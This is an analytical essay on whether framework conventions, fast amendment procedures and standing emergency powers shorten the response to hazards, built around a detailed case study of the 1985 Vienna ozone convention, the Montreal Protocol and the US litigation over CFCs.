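# Framework treaties and standing emergency powers: does legal machinery built in advance speed the response to a hazard?

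## What it means to build legal machinery before the evidence

Governments usually write the law on a hazard after it has done harm. After a medicine injures patients, for example, a legislature holds hearings and passes an act. In some fields, though, governments have put law in place before anyone had proved the hazard. They have signed treaties that commit them to little more than meeting again, agreed in advance on a quick way to tighten a treaty's limits, and given officials statutory powers to use when a later finding calls for them. Examples include the ozone treaties of the 1980s and the emergency clauses in many national laws on products, medicines and disease. Another is the International Health Regulations, under which states report outbreaks and the World Health Organization issues international alerts.

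The argument for building legal machinery before the evidence arrives is that it saves time later. In *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester (2008) wanted states to agree on an international process for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, while its risks were still largely unknown. They argued that the process had to exist before problems occurred because "there will not be sufficient time to create it thereafter". In replies printed alongside the paper, David Rejeski wondered whether states would negotiate without a dramatic event to push them, and Brent Blackwelder, who thought the risks too great to wait for a convention, wanted a moratorium first. Both replies cast doubt on how much time would be saved, because governments may not build the machinery until something goes wrong, and building it also takes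 time.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, whose official British text was published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1980), sets out how states make treaties. It is separate from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. States negotiate a text and then adopt it, either by the consent of all participants or, at an international conference, by a two-thirds vote. Gehring (2007) reports in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution* that environmental negotiators mostly work by consensus, removing objections until nobody blocks the text. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind states to the duties in it.

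States then sign the treaty. If the treaty is subject to ratification, signing only obliges a state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the time between signature and ratification allows a government to win approval at home and pass whatever legislation the treaty needs. A treaty typically enters into force, meaning it becomes legally binding, once a fixed number of states have ratified it. A state that has consented to be bound, and for which the treaty is in force, is called a party, while a state that stays outside the treaty has no obligations under it.

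The 1969 convention's own history shows how long agreement and consent can take. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) records that the conference opened in March 1968 and adopted the text fourteen months later, on 22 May 1969. It then took more than ten years for enough states to consent, and the convention entered into force on 27 January 1980. Britain had ratified in June 1971 and waited eight and a half years for enough others.

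Amending a treaty normally means repeating the process used to make it. An amendment binds only the parties that accept it, and each of them must ratify it. Gehring calls the process cumbersome, and his examples show how slow it can be. States adopted the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in December 1997, but it took about seven years to enter into force. A 1995 amendment to the Basel Convention, banning exports of hazardous waste from rich countries to poorer ones, was still not in force in August 2006.

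### How a statute gives an agency power

The chain is shorter inside a single state. In the United States, an agency's rules have the force of law, but Congress must first grant the agency the power to make them and also sets the procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer*. The Supreme Court wrote in 2022 that agencies "possess only the authority that Congress has provided", as quoted in the Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies*. If a new hazard falls outside the grant, the agency can study it, warn about it and ask for a law, but it cannot issue a binding order.

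A standing authority is a power that the legislature granted before anyone had demonstrated the particular hazard, and that officials can use without new legislation. Such a power nearly always has a trigger, the finding or event that the law requires before officials may act. The wording of the trigger strongly affects how early they can act. An official can act on a few reports if the law requires only reasonable suspicion, but if it requires proof of serious harm, the power may go unused during the period the legislature created it for.

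### Three kinds of machinery

A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims, institutions and procedures and leaves specific duties to later agreements, called protocols. According to Abbott and colleagues, a typical framework convention defines its scope, states objectives and general principles such as precaution, and sets out which bodies will take decisions and how. It often contains firm duties to report and to share research. They concede that such an agreement can have little effect on behaviour in the short term, but they expect it to make later agreements faster, and at lower cost, than starting a treaty from nothing. The United Nations guide likewise credits protocols with a "more simplified and accelerated treaty-making process", though it offers no figures. Protocols may be faster partly because, as *Protocols for the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2000) describes,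 states can settle one issue at a time instead of resolving everything in a single document.

According to Gehring, states concluded the 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution, the 1985 ozone convention and the 1992 climate convention as framework conventions without hard limits because they could not agree on any. He still thinks the form is useful, since regular meetings and shared science keep reluctant governments under pressure. But a protocol is itself a treaty, which each state must ratify to join.

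A fast amendment procedure deals with that burden. Under an opt-out procedure, also called tacit acceptance, a change binds each party that does not object within a set period, often 90 days. A government that does nothing is therefore bound, whereas under the ordinary rule it would not be. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances goes further by allowing "adjustments" to the limits on substances it already controls. An adjustment binds every party after six months, with no ratification needed.

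A standing emergency power is the national counterpart of a framework treaty. Once a set trigger is met, it lets a minister or agency ban, seize or recall products or close premises, often before the hearings an ordinary rule would need. It applies only within the jurisdiction of the state that holds it.

### Response lag as a sum of stages

Response lag is the time from a named, dated piece of evidence to a binding measure or to its effect. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) quotes Milton Friedman, who divided a similar delay in economic policy into the lag before anyone recognises the need for action, the lag between recognition and action, and the lag between the action and its effects. For a hazard, it helps to divide the response into more steps. Someone must detect a signal and assess whether it is real and serious. Officials or states must obtain authority to act, if they lack it, and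 then decide what to do. The decision must take legal effect, and finally companies, travellers or governments must comply.

Authority granted in advance can shorten some of these stages without shortening others. A central bank has standing authority over interest rates and can decide on a change and carry it out in less than a day, whereas tax and spending changes must pass through a slow legislature. But the bank's decision takes about six months to affect the economy, according to Macmillan's *Should Policy Be Active or Passive?*. The same textbook notes that parliamentary systems such as Britain's legislate faster than the American system. A standing power should therefore save less time in Britain than in the United States.

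A framework convention helps mainly in the early stages. Its parties monitor and report, and Gehring argues that organised scientific assessment lets negotiation begin before the problem, or anyone's stake in it, is clear. It also provides a forum, which can be hard to find. The Nordic countries spent about a decade taking the problem of cross-border air pollution from one international body to another before they found one where East and West would both negotiate. A framework convention cannot make states agree on a limit, and they must still ratify the protocol that contains it.

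A fast amendment procedure saves time almost entirely at the stage of taking legal effect, which it can cut from years to months. It does not shorten the bargaining and may prolong it, because a government that cannot decline to ratify later has more reason to resist at the meeting. An emergency power removes the stage of obtaining authority and can shorten the two stages after it. It does not speed detection, and a demanding trigger can lengthen assessment. Compliance mostly depends on other things, such as whether a substitute exists.

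Public health has the best measurements of response by stage. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, reviewed 41 health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. They dated each event's emergence, its first record in any system, the first report to a responsible authority and the completion of seven early actions. The median times were 6 days for detection, 0 for notification and 8 for the early response. Officials named 129 causes of delay. The most common was slow laboratory confirmation, followed by health workers not suspecting the disease and slow release of resources. Lack of legal power was not among the most frequent causes. One would expect this where health ministries already hold the powers they need, and it shows how much delay can remain even then.

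*Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers a larger set of events, 1,435 in Thailand from January 2024 to June 2025. Officials detected 85% of them on time, gave notice of 73% on time and responded to 83% on time, but only 50% met all three targets. If delays at each stage were independent, about 52% would meet all three, close to the observed rate. On that assumption, giving notice of every event on time would raise the share only to about 71%.

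An invented example shows how much the other stages matter. Suppose a country's safety agency has no power over a portable heater that leaks carbon monoxide or a solvent that damages the kidneys after years of exposure. Passing a law on either one takes 240 days.

| Stage | Heater (days) | Solvent (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 12 | 3,000 |
| Assess | 10 | 1,400 |
| Obtain authority | 240 | 240 |
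| Decide | 3 | 160 |
| Take legal effect | 1 | 200 |
| Comply | 14 | 1,000 |
| Total | 280 | 6,000 |
| Total with standing authority | 40 | 5,760 |

For the heater, standing authority cuts the lag by 86%. For the solvent, it cuts a lag of more than sixteen years by 4%, and even that may be an overestimate because stages can overlap. If legislators pass their bill while the toxicologists are still at work, removing the need for a bill saves no time. Funding kidney screening for workers would shorten the solvent's lag far more than any emergency clause.

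### Comparisons that can show an effect

No one can rerun a hazard with different law, so the evidence has to come from comparisons. The cleanest comparison is between two instruments that the same states adopted on the same day. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can adopt both an adjustment, which binds everyone in six months, and an amendment, which must wait for ratifications, at a single meeting. The science, the delegates and the political mood are the same for both, so procedure is the leading explanation for any difference in when they take legal effect. The comparison does not show whether the parties reached agreement any sooner. It is also imperfect because an adjustment can only tighten limits on substances already under control, while an amendment can add new substances, which governments may find harder to accept.

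Another approach follows one institution across a reform. In an interrupted time series, researchers fit the trend before a date and test whether the level or slope changes after it. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* applies this method to cigarette consumption. Its framing separates the effect of adopting a treaty from the effect of measures such as taxes and smoking bans, which may work wherever a government adopts them, and this distinction is useful well beyond tobacco. Before-and-after comparisons are hard to interpret because reforms tend to follow disasters. States rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005, after the SARS epidemic, and an epidemic also brings money, laboratories and political concern. Any of these could explain faster responses afterwards.

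Researchers can also compare similar hazards, some with legal machinery and some without, but this works only if the hazards are similar in other ways that affect response speed. In the data of Bochner and colleagues, the early response took a median of 3 days for viral haemorrhagic fevers and 31 days for outbreaks of vaccine-preventable disease. The groups were small and officials had picked the events, but a tenfold gap between diseases in the same five countries suggests that response speed differs between hazards for reasons unrelated to legal design.

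### Why good machinery and fast action can go together by accident

States choose their legal machinery with the problem in view. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made the classic version of this point in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, arguing that high compliance with treaties is often a sign that the treaties require little. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* likewise argues that a state's decision to sign depends on whether it already expects to comply, so the record of signatories alone cannot show what the treaty changed. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, extends the concern to design, since the structure of a problem shapes both the institution that states build for it and the results by which researchers later judge that institution.

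The Montreal adjustment procedure is a good example of strong legal machinery adopted for an easy problem. Gehring explains that states accepted this far-reaching procedure because they knew which substances it covered and could foresee phasing them out. In 2007 he could find no other treaty that had copied it. If ozone limits then tightened quickly, the conditions that made the procedure acceptable were part of the reason. Framework conventions may face the opposite bias. States have often chosen them when they could not agree on duties, so a slow record partly reflects hard problems, and a comparison that ignores this will make these conventions look less effective than they are.

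Events outside the law can also prompt action. A company may bring a cheap substitute to market, or an accident may frighten voters, and the response then passes through whatever legal channel is open. An evaluator can check whether officials used the machinery or left it idle and took another route, and how long that other route took for a comparable measure. The time saved by the machinery is at most the difference between the two.

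The speed of a response should be measured between two named, dated events, so that anyone can check it. The first might be a published paper, an official report, a first recorded case or the adoption of a treaty. The moment when the evidence became decisive is a poor starting point, because people will date it later or earlier depending on whether they think the response was quick or slow. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 came thirty months after the ozone convention of March 1985 and thirteen years after the 1974 paper that first warned that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone. Both spans are correct, but readers can't interpret either without knowing its starting event.

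## The 1985 Vienna Convention and the thirty months to the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable, non-toxic gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and plastic foams. Nangle (1989) explains in *Stratospheric Ozone* that their stability makes them dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone repeatedly, which lets more of the radiation that causes skin cancer reach the ground.

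Governments restricted CFCs separately before they negotiated a treaty. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway, Sweden and Belgium passed their own bans. The European Economic Community (EEC) cut its use of CFCs in spray cans by 30% from the 1976 level and agreed not to expand its capacity to make the gases. These policies later became the two sides' negotiating positions.

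### Four years of talks without a limit

The governing council of UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, opened talks on an ozone convention on 26 May 1981. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) lists seven meetings between January 1982 and January 1985. Finland, Norway and Sweden brought a draft convention to the first meeting and later drafted CFC controls to go with it. By the last meeting, the experts had a convention almost ready to sign and a fourth draft of a protocol, which still contained two rival versions of the article on controls.

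Canada, speaking for six countries, presented a menu of four options that it described as roughly equal in effect. The American expert liked the menu because it would suit countries in different circumstances and reward those that had already cut their use. The EEC's expert objected that it amounted to a ban on CFC spray cans and did not require its sponsors to limit production. The EEC wanted to cap production capacity instead. The Americans considered this hardly a limit, because capacity was so far above output that the ozone layer might suffer irreparable damage before the cap restricted production.

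Each side wanted the other to adopt something close to its own existing law, and each was right about the weakness of the other's plan. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, told the experts that use of the two main CFCs in spray cans had fallen by 51% since 1976, while other uses had grown by 56%. A spray-can ban would not have covered the growing uses, and a cap well above current output would not have reduced output for years.

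Negotiating both a convention and a protocol also gave reluctant governments a procedural reason to wait. One expert argued that states should not finish the protocol until they had adopted the convention. Others wanted both at once, to act before the damage was done.

### What states adopted in Vienna

Thirty-six states took part in the conference of 18 to 22 March 1985 and adopted the convention on the last day. The *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law, 1985) obliges parties to research the chemistry of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss on health and climate, and alternative substances. They must also monitor the layer, exchange scientific, commercial and legal information, and report on what they have done. Phrases such as "as appropriate" soften most of these duties.

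Article 2 comes closest to setting a limit. It requires parties to adopt measures to control activities "should it be found" that these have, or are likely to have, adverse effects through damage to the ozone layer. This condition is a partial trigger, but the article doesn't specify who makes the finding, what standard of proof applies or which measures must follow. A government that doubted the science could therefore conclude that the condition had not yet been met.

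The rest of the convention sets out procedures. A conference of the parties reviews the science and may adopt protocols if the secretariat has circulated the text six months earlier. Parties adopt amendments by consensus if they can. Otherwise, amendments to the convention need a three-quarters vote and amendments to a protocol need two-thirds. All amendments then go to ratification. Annexes take effect for any party that does not object within six months. States were therefore willing to accept tacit consent as early as 1985, though only for annexes on scientific, technical and administrative matters.

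On CFCs, the conference could only pass a resolution, which UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) reproduces. Delegates asked Tolba to convene a new working group on a protocol covering short-term and long-term controls. They urged governments to sponsor a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls, and told the working group to take account of a large scientific assessment then under way. They authorised Tolba to call a diplomatic conference "if possible in 1987". They also made a non-binding request that all states control their CFC emissions as far as practicable in the meantime.

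UNEP's *Draft Resolution on a Protocol Concerning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1985) is dated the first day of the conference, so delegates had probably given up on a protocol before the week began. They also seem to have expected slow ratification, since the resolution called for both the new working group and the 1987 conference to go ahead "pending the entry into force" of the convention.

### From Vienna to Montreal

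UNEP's governing council confirmed the plan in May 1985, and the workshop met in two parts. Italy hosted the first in Rome (UNEP, *Report of the First Part of the Workshop*, 1986), and the second met in Leesburg, Virginia, at the invitation of the United States (UNEP, *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop*, 1986). Formal negotiation did not resume until December 1986, more than twenty months after Vienna. The European Commission sought authority to take part only eleven days before the opening (EU Monitor, *Authorization of the Commission to participate in the negotiations for a protocol*, 1986). The protocol was signed in Montreal nine months after the talks resumed (National Security Archive, *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero*, 2024).

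The right-hand column of the table counts the states that had ratified the convention, or joined it by an equivalent step, by each date.

| Date | Event | States that had joined the convention |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May 1981 | UNEP's governing council opens talks | – |
| 22 March 1985 | States adopt the convention and the CFC resolution | 0 |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole in *Nature* | 0 |
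| 26–30 May 1986 | First workshop, Rome | 0 |
| 8–12 September 1986 | Second workshop, Leesburg | 5 |
| 1–5 December 1986 | First negotiating session, Geneva | 8 |
| 23–27 February 1987 | Second session, Vienna | 8 |
| 27–30 April 1987 | Third session, Geneva | 8 |
| 16 September 1987 | States adopt the Montreal Protocol | 14 |
| 22 September 1988 | The convention enters into force | 26 |
| 1 January 1989 | The protocol enters into force | In force |

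The EEC changed its position the most in these months. At the December session, according to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986), it offered to limit production of two CFCs, possibly at 1986 levels, where it had earlier offered only to cap capacity. By February, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), it supported an early freeze and accepted that some reduction could be a sensible precaution. In September it agreed to a treaty that would roughly halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The Americans had first asked for an immediate freeze and eventual cuts of up to 95%.

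The hardest remaining dispute was over whether to limit production or consumption. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the control article for the United States, described it in an oral history published by ADST, an association that records the memories of American diplomats. The EEC, which exported about 40% of its output, wanted to limit production alone. Under such a limit, a producer that makes 100 tonnes and exports 40 could cut production by 40% by ending its exports, without reducing its own use. The Americans wanted to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Over dinner and beer, Reinstein and a counterpart from the European Commission worked out that the treaty could control both. Neither was authorized to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the compromise until after the final session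 in Montreal had begun.

The plan made in 1985 also hindered negotiations over which chemicals to cover. UNEP's council had asked for a protocol on fully halogenated CFCs, and in December 1986 many delegates insisted that the group had no power to discuss anything else. An equal number disagreed. The chairman postponed the question, and the final text covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

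### A protocol older than its parent treaty

The convention needed twenty ratifications to enter into force. According to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1988), Uganda supplied the twentieth on 24 June 1988, and the convention took effect ninety days later, on 22 September. The Montreal Protocol had been adopted a year and six days earlier. Hansard (1985) records that William Waldegrave, a British minister, told Parliament in March 1985 that Britain expected to sign the convention shortly, but Britain did not ratify it until May 1987.

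The convention did not bind any state during the negotiation. Its conference of the parties could not meet until the convention entered into force, so states could not use its procedure for adopting protocols. They adopted the Montreal Protocol at an ordinary diplomatic conference of the kind foreseen in the 1985 resolution.

The convention's procedure might even have slowed the delegates down. Under the six-month rule, the secretariat would have had to circulate a text by mid-March 1987, when the Americans and Europeans still disagreed about what to measure. The delegates could perhaps have circulated a draft with gaps, but the rule would hardly have helped. The convention could also have delayed the protocol, because a state must join the convention before it joins a protocol, or at the same time. But the convention entered into force 101 days before the protocol.

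The convention's contribution by September 1987 must therefore have come from the meetings around it and from political commitment. The resolution gave negotiators a mandate, a target year and a list of preparatory work. Advocates of controls could cite Article 2, and delegates did cite it in the resolution as a reason to continue the talks. Gehring adds that negotiating inside an existing organisation is cheaper, since its staff already prepare documents, arrange translation and run the meetings. But that organisation was UNEP, which had been running the ozone talks since 1981. UNEP's report on the December 1986 session cites a governing council decision as the authority for the meeting. Formally, the council could have ordered the same negotiations even if the Vienna conference had adopted no treaty.

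### How much the ozone hole explains

A popular explanation for the speed is the ozone hole, the seasonal collapse of ozone over Antarctica that British scientists reported in May 1985. States had adopted the convention two months earlier, so the discovery can't have prompted it, although a United Nations (2018) handbook on the convention credits the discovery, along with earlier research, with prompting both treaties. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* claims only that the discovery spurred on the protocol.

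Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gave the ozone hole much less weight. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), he told the US Senate that most scientists at the time regarded the hole as an anomaly that did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements showed no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. The case for controls rested on computer projections, so Benedick describes the protocol as a preventive measure. Proof that CFCs caused the hole came only in March 1988, six months after the signing, as he also noted in a 2001 address.

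According to the minutes, delegates did discuss the hole. UNEP's deputy head raised it in his opening speech in December 1986. Argentina, whose southern border is close to the affected area, raised it then and again in February. Reinstein remembered the discovery as one of the big events affecting the negotiations. But these speakers came from governments and bodies that already wanted controls. The EEC was the one that changed its position, and in February its delegate attributed the new policy to a helpful note from the chairman and did not mention Antarctica. The minutes are compatible with Benedick's account of the scientific case. However, governments rarely admit to acting out of alarm, so the minutes cannot establish how much the hole mattered politically or rule out an effect on European ministers or voters.

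Delegates had chosen 1987 as the target year before the paper on the ozone hole appeared, so the discovery did not set the schedule. The discovery may have helped them meet that date, or agree on a 50% cut when they might otherwise have settled for a freeze. If it was the main cause of the protocol, governments would probably have agreed on one at about the same time without the convention, because UNEP already had a working group, a draft and a list of invited governments.

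### An American statute and a lawsuit

The United States had its own standing authority over CFCs. Section 157 of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1977, required the head of the EPA to propose controls on any substance that "in his judgment may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere", if that effect might reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare. This was a low trigger because, as Nangle points out, nobody had to show that harm had occurred.

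For years the agency did not use this power. In October 1980 the EPA published advance notice of a rule to freeze emissions from uses other than spray cans, calling those emissions a significant and increasing threat to health, but it never finished the rule. In 1983, under a new administration, it told Congress that the science had serious gaps and that the agency had no immediate plans to regulate further.

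The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the EPA on 27 November 1984. It argued that the 1980 notice amounted to the finding that the statute required, so the EPA now had to issue rules. The parties settled in December 1985, and a judge approved the terms on 17 May 1986. According to *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions on the Regulation of Ozone-depleting Substances* (Colson and Kennedy, 1987), the settlement required the EPA to propose rules, or explain why it would not, by 1 May 1987 and to reach a final decision by 1 November 1987. A later change moved these dates to 1 December 1987 and 1 August 1988. The order fixed only the timing, and the agency could still decide against regulation.

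That freedom was more limited than it seemed. Colson and Kennedy, who advised the State Department, warned in June 1987 that a decision to do nothing would probably not survive a court challenge, given what the government had already put on record about the risk. American officials therefore went to Montreal expecting that their own companies would soon face limits whether or not foreign companies did. David Doniger, a lawyer at the council, recalls in NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* that this gave the administration a reason to want a treaty, since American firms would otherwise have been at a disadvantage. Doniger's group brought the suit and has an interest in this account, but the State Department's own papers support part of it. In July 1986 Kennedy had described the link between the court's deadline and the treaty talks as obvious and suggested that the two processes should converge at some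 point.

They did, and the treaty also influenced the domestic timetable. The revised schedule put the EPA's deadline after the Montreal conference, and the agency published its proposal to carry out the protocol on 14 December 1987, more than seven years after the 1980 notice. Although Section 157 had a precautionary trigger and a mandatory duty, it produced no rule on CFCs until an outside group had sued and other countries had agreed to act too. The right to sue appears to have mattered at least as much as the wording of the trigger.

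Without the convention, the lawsuit would have run on the same schedule, since none of its steps depended on Vienna. The United States would probably have had domestic controls in 1988 and a strong reason to press for a treaty, which the Clean Air Act already called on the President to seek. But American rules would not have bound European producers.

American support for controls also explains less than it seems to, because the United States had wanted them in January 1985 and failed to get them. By December 1986 it was asking instead for a freeze followed by deep cuts in all uses, including those on which American industry still depended, so the EEC could no longer object that the Americans were only proposing what they had already done. The administration was divided. Benedick said that some officials tried to replace him in 1987, and Doniger recalls that Donald Hodel, a cabinet secretary,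 favoured a "personal protection plan" instead of a treaty. Doniger's colleagues told reporters that this meant hats and sunglasses, and by his account the ridicule turned public opinion firmly against CFCs.

### Industry and its substitutes

*The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* (1989) lists acceptable substitutes, better science and public concern as three main sources of the protocol. The role of substitutes is plausible. In February 1987 the American delegate described the US chemical industry as willing to develop substitutes and support controls, and contrasted it with the company representatives on other delegations. Reinstein recalled that DuPont, the American producer, was working on replacements and that Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries did not yet have them. On this view, a treaty would help whichever firm was ahead in developing substitutes,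 and governments' positions partly followed those of their companies. As a European example, Benedick cites an official EEC instruction drafted on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem.

The evidence on American industry is more mixed than the delegate suggested. Doniger remembers producers still fighting controls and looking for allies inside the administration. Both accounts may be true, because a company can accept some international limit and still resist a deep one. The substitutes were also not ready. When states adopted the protocol, manufacturers warned that it would raise the price of CFCs, and an industry group put the cost to the United States at $1 billion or more by the end of the century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. Reinstein thought the treaty itself gave companies the signal to start producing the substitutes.

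If the timetable depended on research in company laboratories, the convention made little difference to it. But if firms invested because they expected regulation, the public target of a 1987 conference and the American court deadline may each have helped. The two fell in the same year, and both came before the first formal session, so their effects on investment are hard to separate.

### Shared science, and the timetable without a convention

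Benedick gives the most credit to a body of evidence that all sides accepted. In 1984 two American agencies, NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, began an international assessment of the ozone layer with partners including UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization, the European Commission and the German research ministry. About 150 scientists worked on it for more than a year and produced nearly 1,100 pages. European officials could not easily dismiss a study their own institutions had co-sponsored. Benedick considered this shared analysis the precondition for agreement between governments whose opening positions seemed irreconcilable.

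Parson's history of the ozone effort, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), also puts assessment at the centre. He argues that authoritative assessments changed what governments did in a way that the same scientific findings, however well known and well verified, had not. This fits the record of the early 1980s. In January 1985, each side cited recent science as support for its own plan. A joint assessment made this harder by narrowing the claims that a delegate could credibly make.

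Parson's argument supports building some things in advance, but the convention did not produce the assessment. The assessment's sponsors began work a year before the Vienna conference, and it would have appeared without a treaty. Vienna added the resolution's instruction that negotiators take the assessment into account, and workshops where delegates could compare control strategies against agreed criteria before bargaining over them. At the December 1986 session, UNEP's deputy head called this preparation a solid groundwork. By the end of the session, the chairman could list several points on which the rival proposals agreed, including limits on the main CFCs and a regular review of the science.

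In none of these accounts did the convention's legal force affect the timing. If the Vienna conference had ended without a treaty, UNEP's council could still have renewed the working group's mandate, and the group would have had the same draft protocol, by then in its fifth revision. The convention may therefore have saved little or no time. But a conference that adopts nothing is a public failure, and governments might have dropped the subject for a year or two. The convention gave them a success to report and a reason to meet again, which could have saved some months, though the number can't be measured from the record.

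The time saved looks larger in comparison with a world that had no ozone talks before 1985. Negotiators would then have started without a forum, a draft or knowledge of one another's objections. The earlier talks had taken eight months to reach their first meeting and three more years to produce a nearly finished convention. Much of that work carried over into the protocol, so negotiators starting from nothing in May 1985 would probably have missed the 1987 date. However, the total response time should include those earlier talks. Counting from UNEP's decision of May 1981, states took six years and four months to adopt a limit on CFCs, which became binding fifteen months later.

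## Framework treaties on other hazards: faster agreement or a substitute for it

DeSombre (2000) writes in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that the ozone treaties popularised starting with a framework convention, but she doubts that other problems will be as easy. Scientists could resolve the uncertainty about ozone more readily than they are likely to on comparable issues. The ozone-depleting chemicals were man-made and had a limited range of uses, and governments found it fairly simple to align producers' interests with a phase-out.

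DeSombre still credits the two-step form with producing a stronger agreement, and sooner, than if states had waited to negotiate until they could accept serious cuts. But waiting was only one alternative, since UNEP's talks could have continued without a convention. Treaties on air pollution, climate and tobacco are a harder test of the form, because their negotiators lacked most of these advantages.

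### What a weak first treaty can do

A framework convention keeps reluctant governments under pressure, and it may also change what they want. Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester expect shared research to show each government's interest groups what they stand to gain or lose. They also report a bolder claim by the lawyers Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope, who argue that states going straight to a demanding treaty may make insincere commitments because they have not yet built up trust.

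Lawrence Susskind, who studies negotiation at MIT, accepts part of this argument. In *Environmental Diplomacy* (1994), he writes that campaigners can point to a signed convention as proof that their government owes further action, and that domestic opposition sometimes weakens over time. One of his examples is the Barcelona Convention of the 1970s, under which Mediterranean states agreed to monitor pollution but not to reduce it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom drew the opposite lesson from the Mediterranean case. They wrote that the states had reached consensus by leaving out any meaningful restriction on dumping, and that pollution had since increased (quoted in Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, 2013).

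One of Susskind's main complaints about the two-step form is that it is slow. Ten years passed between the first call for a treaty on trade in endangered species and its signature in 1973, and negotiations on the law of the sea also took ten years. But both treaties contained detailed duties from the start, so neither shows that framework conventions in particular are slow. In a later essay, *Strengthening the Global Environmental Treaty System* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008), he wrote that a convention usually follows a decade or more of talks. The climate convention was much quicker. Abbott and colleagues report that states negotiated it in eighteen months because the UN General Assembly had told them to have it ready for the 1992 Earth Summit.

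His objections to the content of these treaties are harder to answer. A convention that everyone can sign tends to contain only what the most reluctant governments will accept. The Basel Convention requires states to dispose of hazardous waste in an "environmentally sound manner" and lets each state decide what that means. In 1991 African states adopted their own, stricter treaty, which banned imports of such waste. Delegates may also endorse a vague policy without working out what it would require, and that policy then restricts the people who draft the protocol.

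Susskind also argues that negotiating protocols one at a time narrows the bargaining. Each protocol may be quicker to negotiate, but governments lose the chance to trade concessions across issues.

A framework convention may even become a substitute for action. Susskind points out in the later essay that political leaders can win credit at home for signing a treaty they never intend to ratify. If voters take the signature as proof that the government has dealt with the problem, the convention weakens the pressure to act that it was supposed to create.

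### Whether weak treaties grow stronger

In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist George Downs (1998) responded to a school he called transformationalist. Its members held that enforcement provisions deter states from joining and divide those that do, whereas discussion and shared information gradually move a weak regime towards serious commitments. Data from twenty-one environmental agreements led Downs to doubt that this process was reliable, and his case studies suggested that changes in relative prices advanced cooperation more than deliberation did.

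Downs explains this by the incentive to cheat. Early agreements are often easy to keep because they require so little, and a state gains nothing by breaking a promise to attend meetings. But a state can save money by breaking a limit on pollution, and the more it would save, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. A regime that moves from reports to limits therefore needs more enforcement. In a set of multilateral environmental agreements, Downs found a correlation of 0.74 between the extent of enforcement and an agreement's depth, meaning how much it requires states to change their behaviour. Yet almost all the environmental treaties that Susskind surveyed relied on states to report on and police themselves.

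The correlation doesn't show that enforcement made the deeper agreements possible, since governments that want serious limits may ask for both. Twenty-one agreements is also a small sample, and slow progress may reflect hard problems more than weak treaties. Downs pursued the argument with Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom in a 2000 article on the transformational approach, subtitled "Triumph of Hope or Experience?" Bernauer and colleagues cite that article as one source of the prevailing view that weak treaties attract more states but solve less.

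States can instead begin with a small group that accepts serious duties and then admit others. Abbott and colleagues call this the plurilateral route, and Downs's data suggested that enforcement hindered such expansion less than critics feared. The Montreal Protocol partly fits this description. Gehring notes that 58 states and the European Community attended the conference, but only 25 states and the Community signed immediately. These signatories included most of the major polluters.

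Bernauer and colleagues describe a formal model by Michael Gilligan in which a treaty's depth and membership conflict only if every member must adopt the same level of policy. The conflict disappears if the treaty can set different levels for different states.

Bernauer and colleagues tested the idea on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They counted how many states had ratified each one by 2006, adjusted for how long it had been open, and estimated how the count varied with the treaty's design. Quantified targets were associated with 30% fewer ratifications and dispute settlement provisions with 29% more, while monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference. Assistance for developing countries had by far the largest association, with 648% more ratifications, or over seven times as many.

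These results suggest that governments can add targets to a treaty without losing most of its members, especially if they also offer money or technical help. However, the sample contains only treaties that states concluded. Negotiators may already have removed terms that would have kept states away, and Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the results could therefore understate how much targets deter states from joining. The enforcement provisions may also have been too weak to discourage states.

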